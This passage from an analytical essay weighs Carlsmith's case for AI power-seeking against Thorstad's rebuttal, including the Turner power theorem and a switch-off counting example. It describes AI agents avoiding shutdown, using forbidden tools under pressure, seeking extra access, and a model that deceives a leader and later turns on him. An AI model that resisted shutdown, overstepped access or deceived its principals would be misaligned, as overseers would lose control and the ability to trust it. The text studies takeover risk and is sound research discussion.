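Carlsmith's evidence includes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide and seek in a simulated world. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or for finding the other team, yet they learned to seize boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was simple and that nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour. He treats the general claim as empirical and says it could turn out to be false. In 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later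 raised it above 10%.

Carlsmith argues that most people don't try to rule the world because power is usually hard for them to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable system might find many kinds of power as easy to get as that cheque.

This kind of power-seeking differs from a will to dominate as defined here, because control is only a means to the system's real objective. A system that could reach its objective more easily another way might leave people alone.

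### Does useful mean sought?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that we can predict from this what an agent will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and he thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

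He agrees that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. But a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without being dangerous, and the usual examples of badly mistaken goals come from simple agents, such as one that collected keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand more about what people want than those agents did. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours and experimenting on them, it said no and gave moral reasons.

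That conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act. In the workplace simulations described earlier, models almost always recognised that a tool was forbidden, but many used it anyway under pressure.

Thorstad also examines a set of mathematical results by Turner and colleagues from 2021, which are often taken to show that most agents will seek power. They define the power of a situation *s* as

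$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The average is over the goals the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent turns out to have.

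In a simplified version of the argument, an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are randomly assigned different values, the highest value falls on an outcome that requires staying on in 18 of the 24 possible orderings, so three-quarters of these possible agents would rather not be switched off. The share grows if staying on makes more outcomes available.

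Thorstad answers with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" outcome with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If there are 12 of these states and three other outcomes, the same reasoning implies that 12 in 15 possible agents would choose a harmless state. Either the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent wouldn't treat the harmless states as 12 separate options, in which case counting outcomes isn't a good guide to its behaviour.

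His deeper objection is that training doesn't assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make an ordinary person likely to harm her. The likelihood of harm depends on how the agent came to have its values.

This is a strong reply to the theorem, but it shows only that the argument fails. Catastrophic power-seeking might still happen for some other reason. The reply is also less reassuring about a domination project than about an ordinary company. Thorstad's agents hold back because they care about several things, including other people's welfare and the law. A project that removes a model's refusals and trains it to put one person above the law is trying to remove those restraints.

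Carlsmith raises the hopeful possibility that ordinary training might teach systems not to consider plans for unauthorised power at all. This fits a domination project badly, because a model that helps plan a seizure of power must spend its time judging which plans would bring control, how to hide them and who might resist. It would have the relevant knowledge and the habit of using it, and to seek power for itself it would only need to change its view of who should have control.

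No experiment has tested whether a model trained to gain power for one person also seeks power for itself. The closest evidence is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents sought extra access because it might help with their test. The attack supports Carlsmith's view that capable systems will seek access as a means to other goals, but it doesn't show that they would go on to disempower people, the step Thorstad disputes.

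A leader couldn't tell whether his AI was loyal by watching how well the takeover was going. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover by a company head with a loyal AI would look basically identical, from the outside, to one in which the AI was using him and would later turn on him. The group hopes this will deter some people from trying. But it would do little to deter a leader who was sure of his model's loyalty, and a model that was using him would have a strong reason to maintain his confidence.
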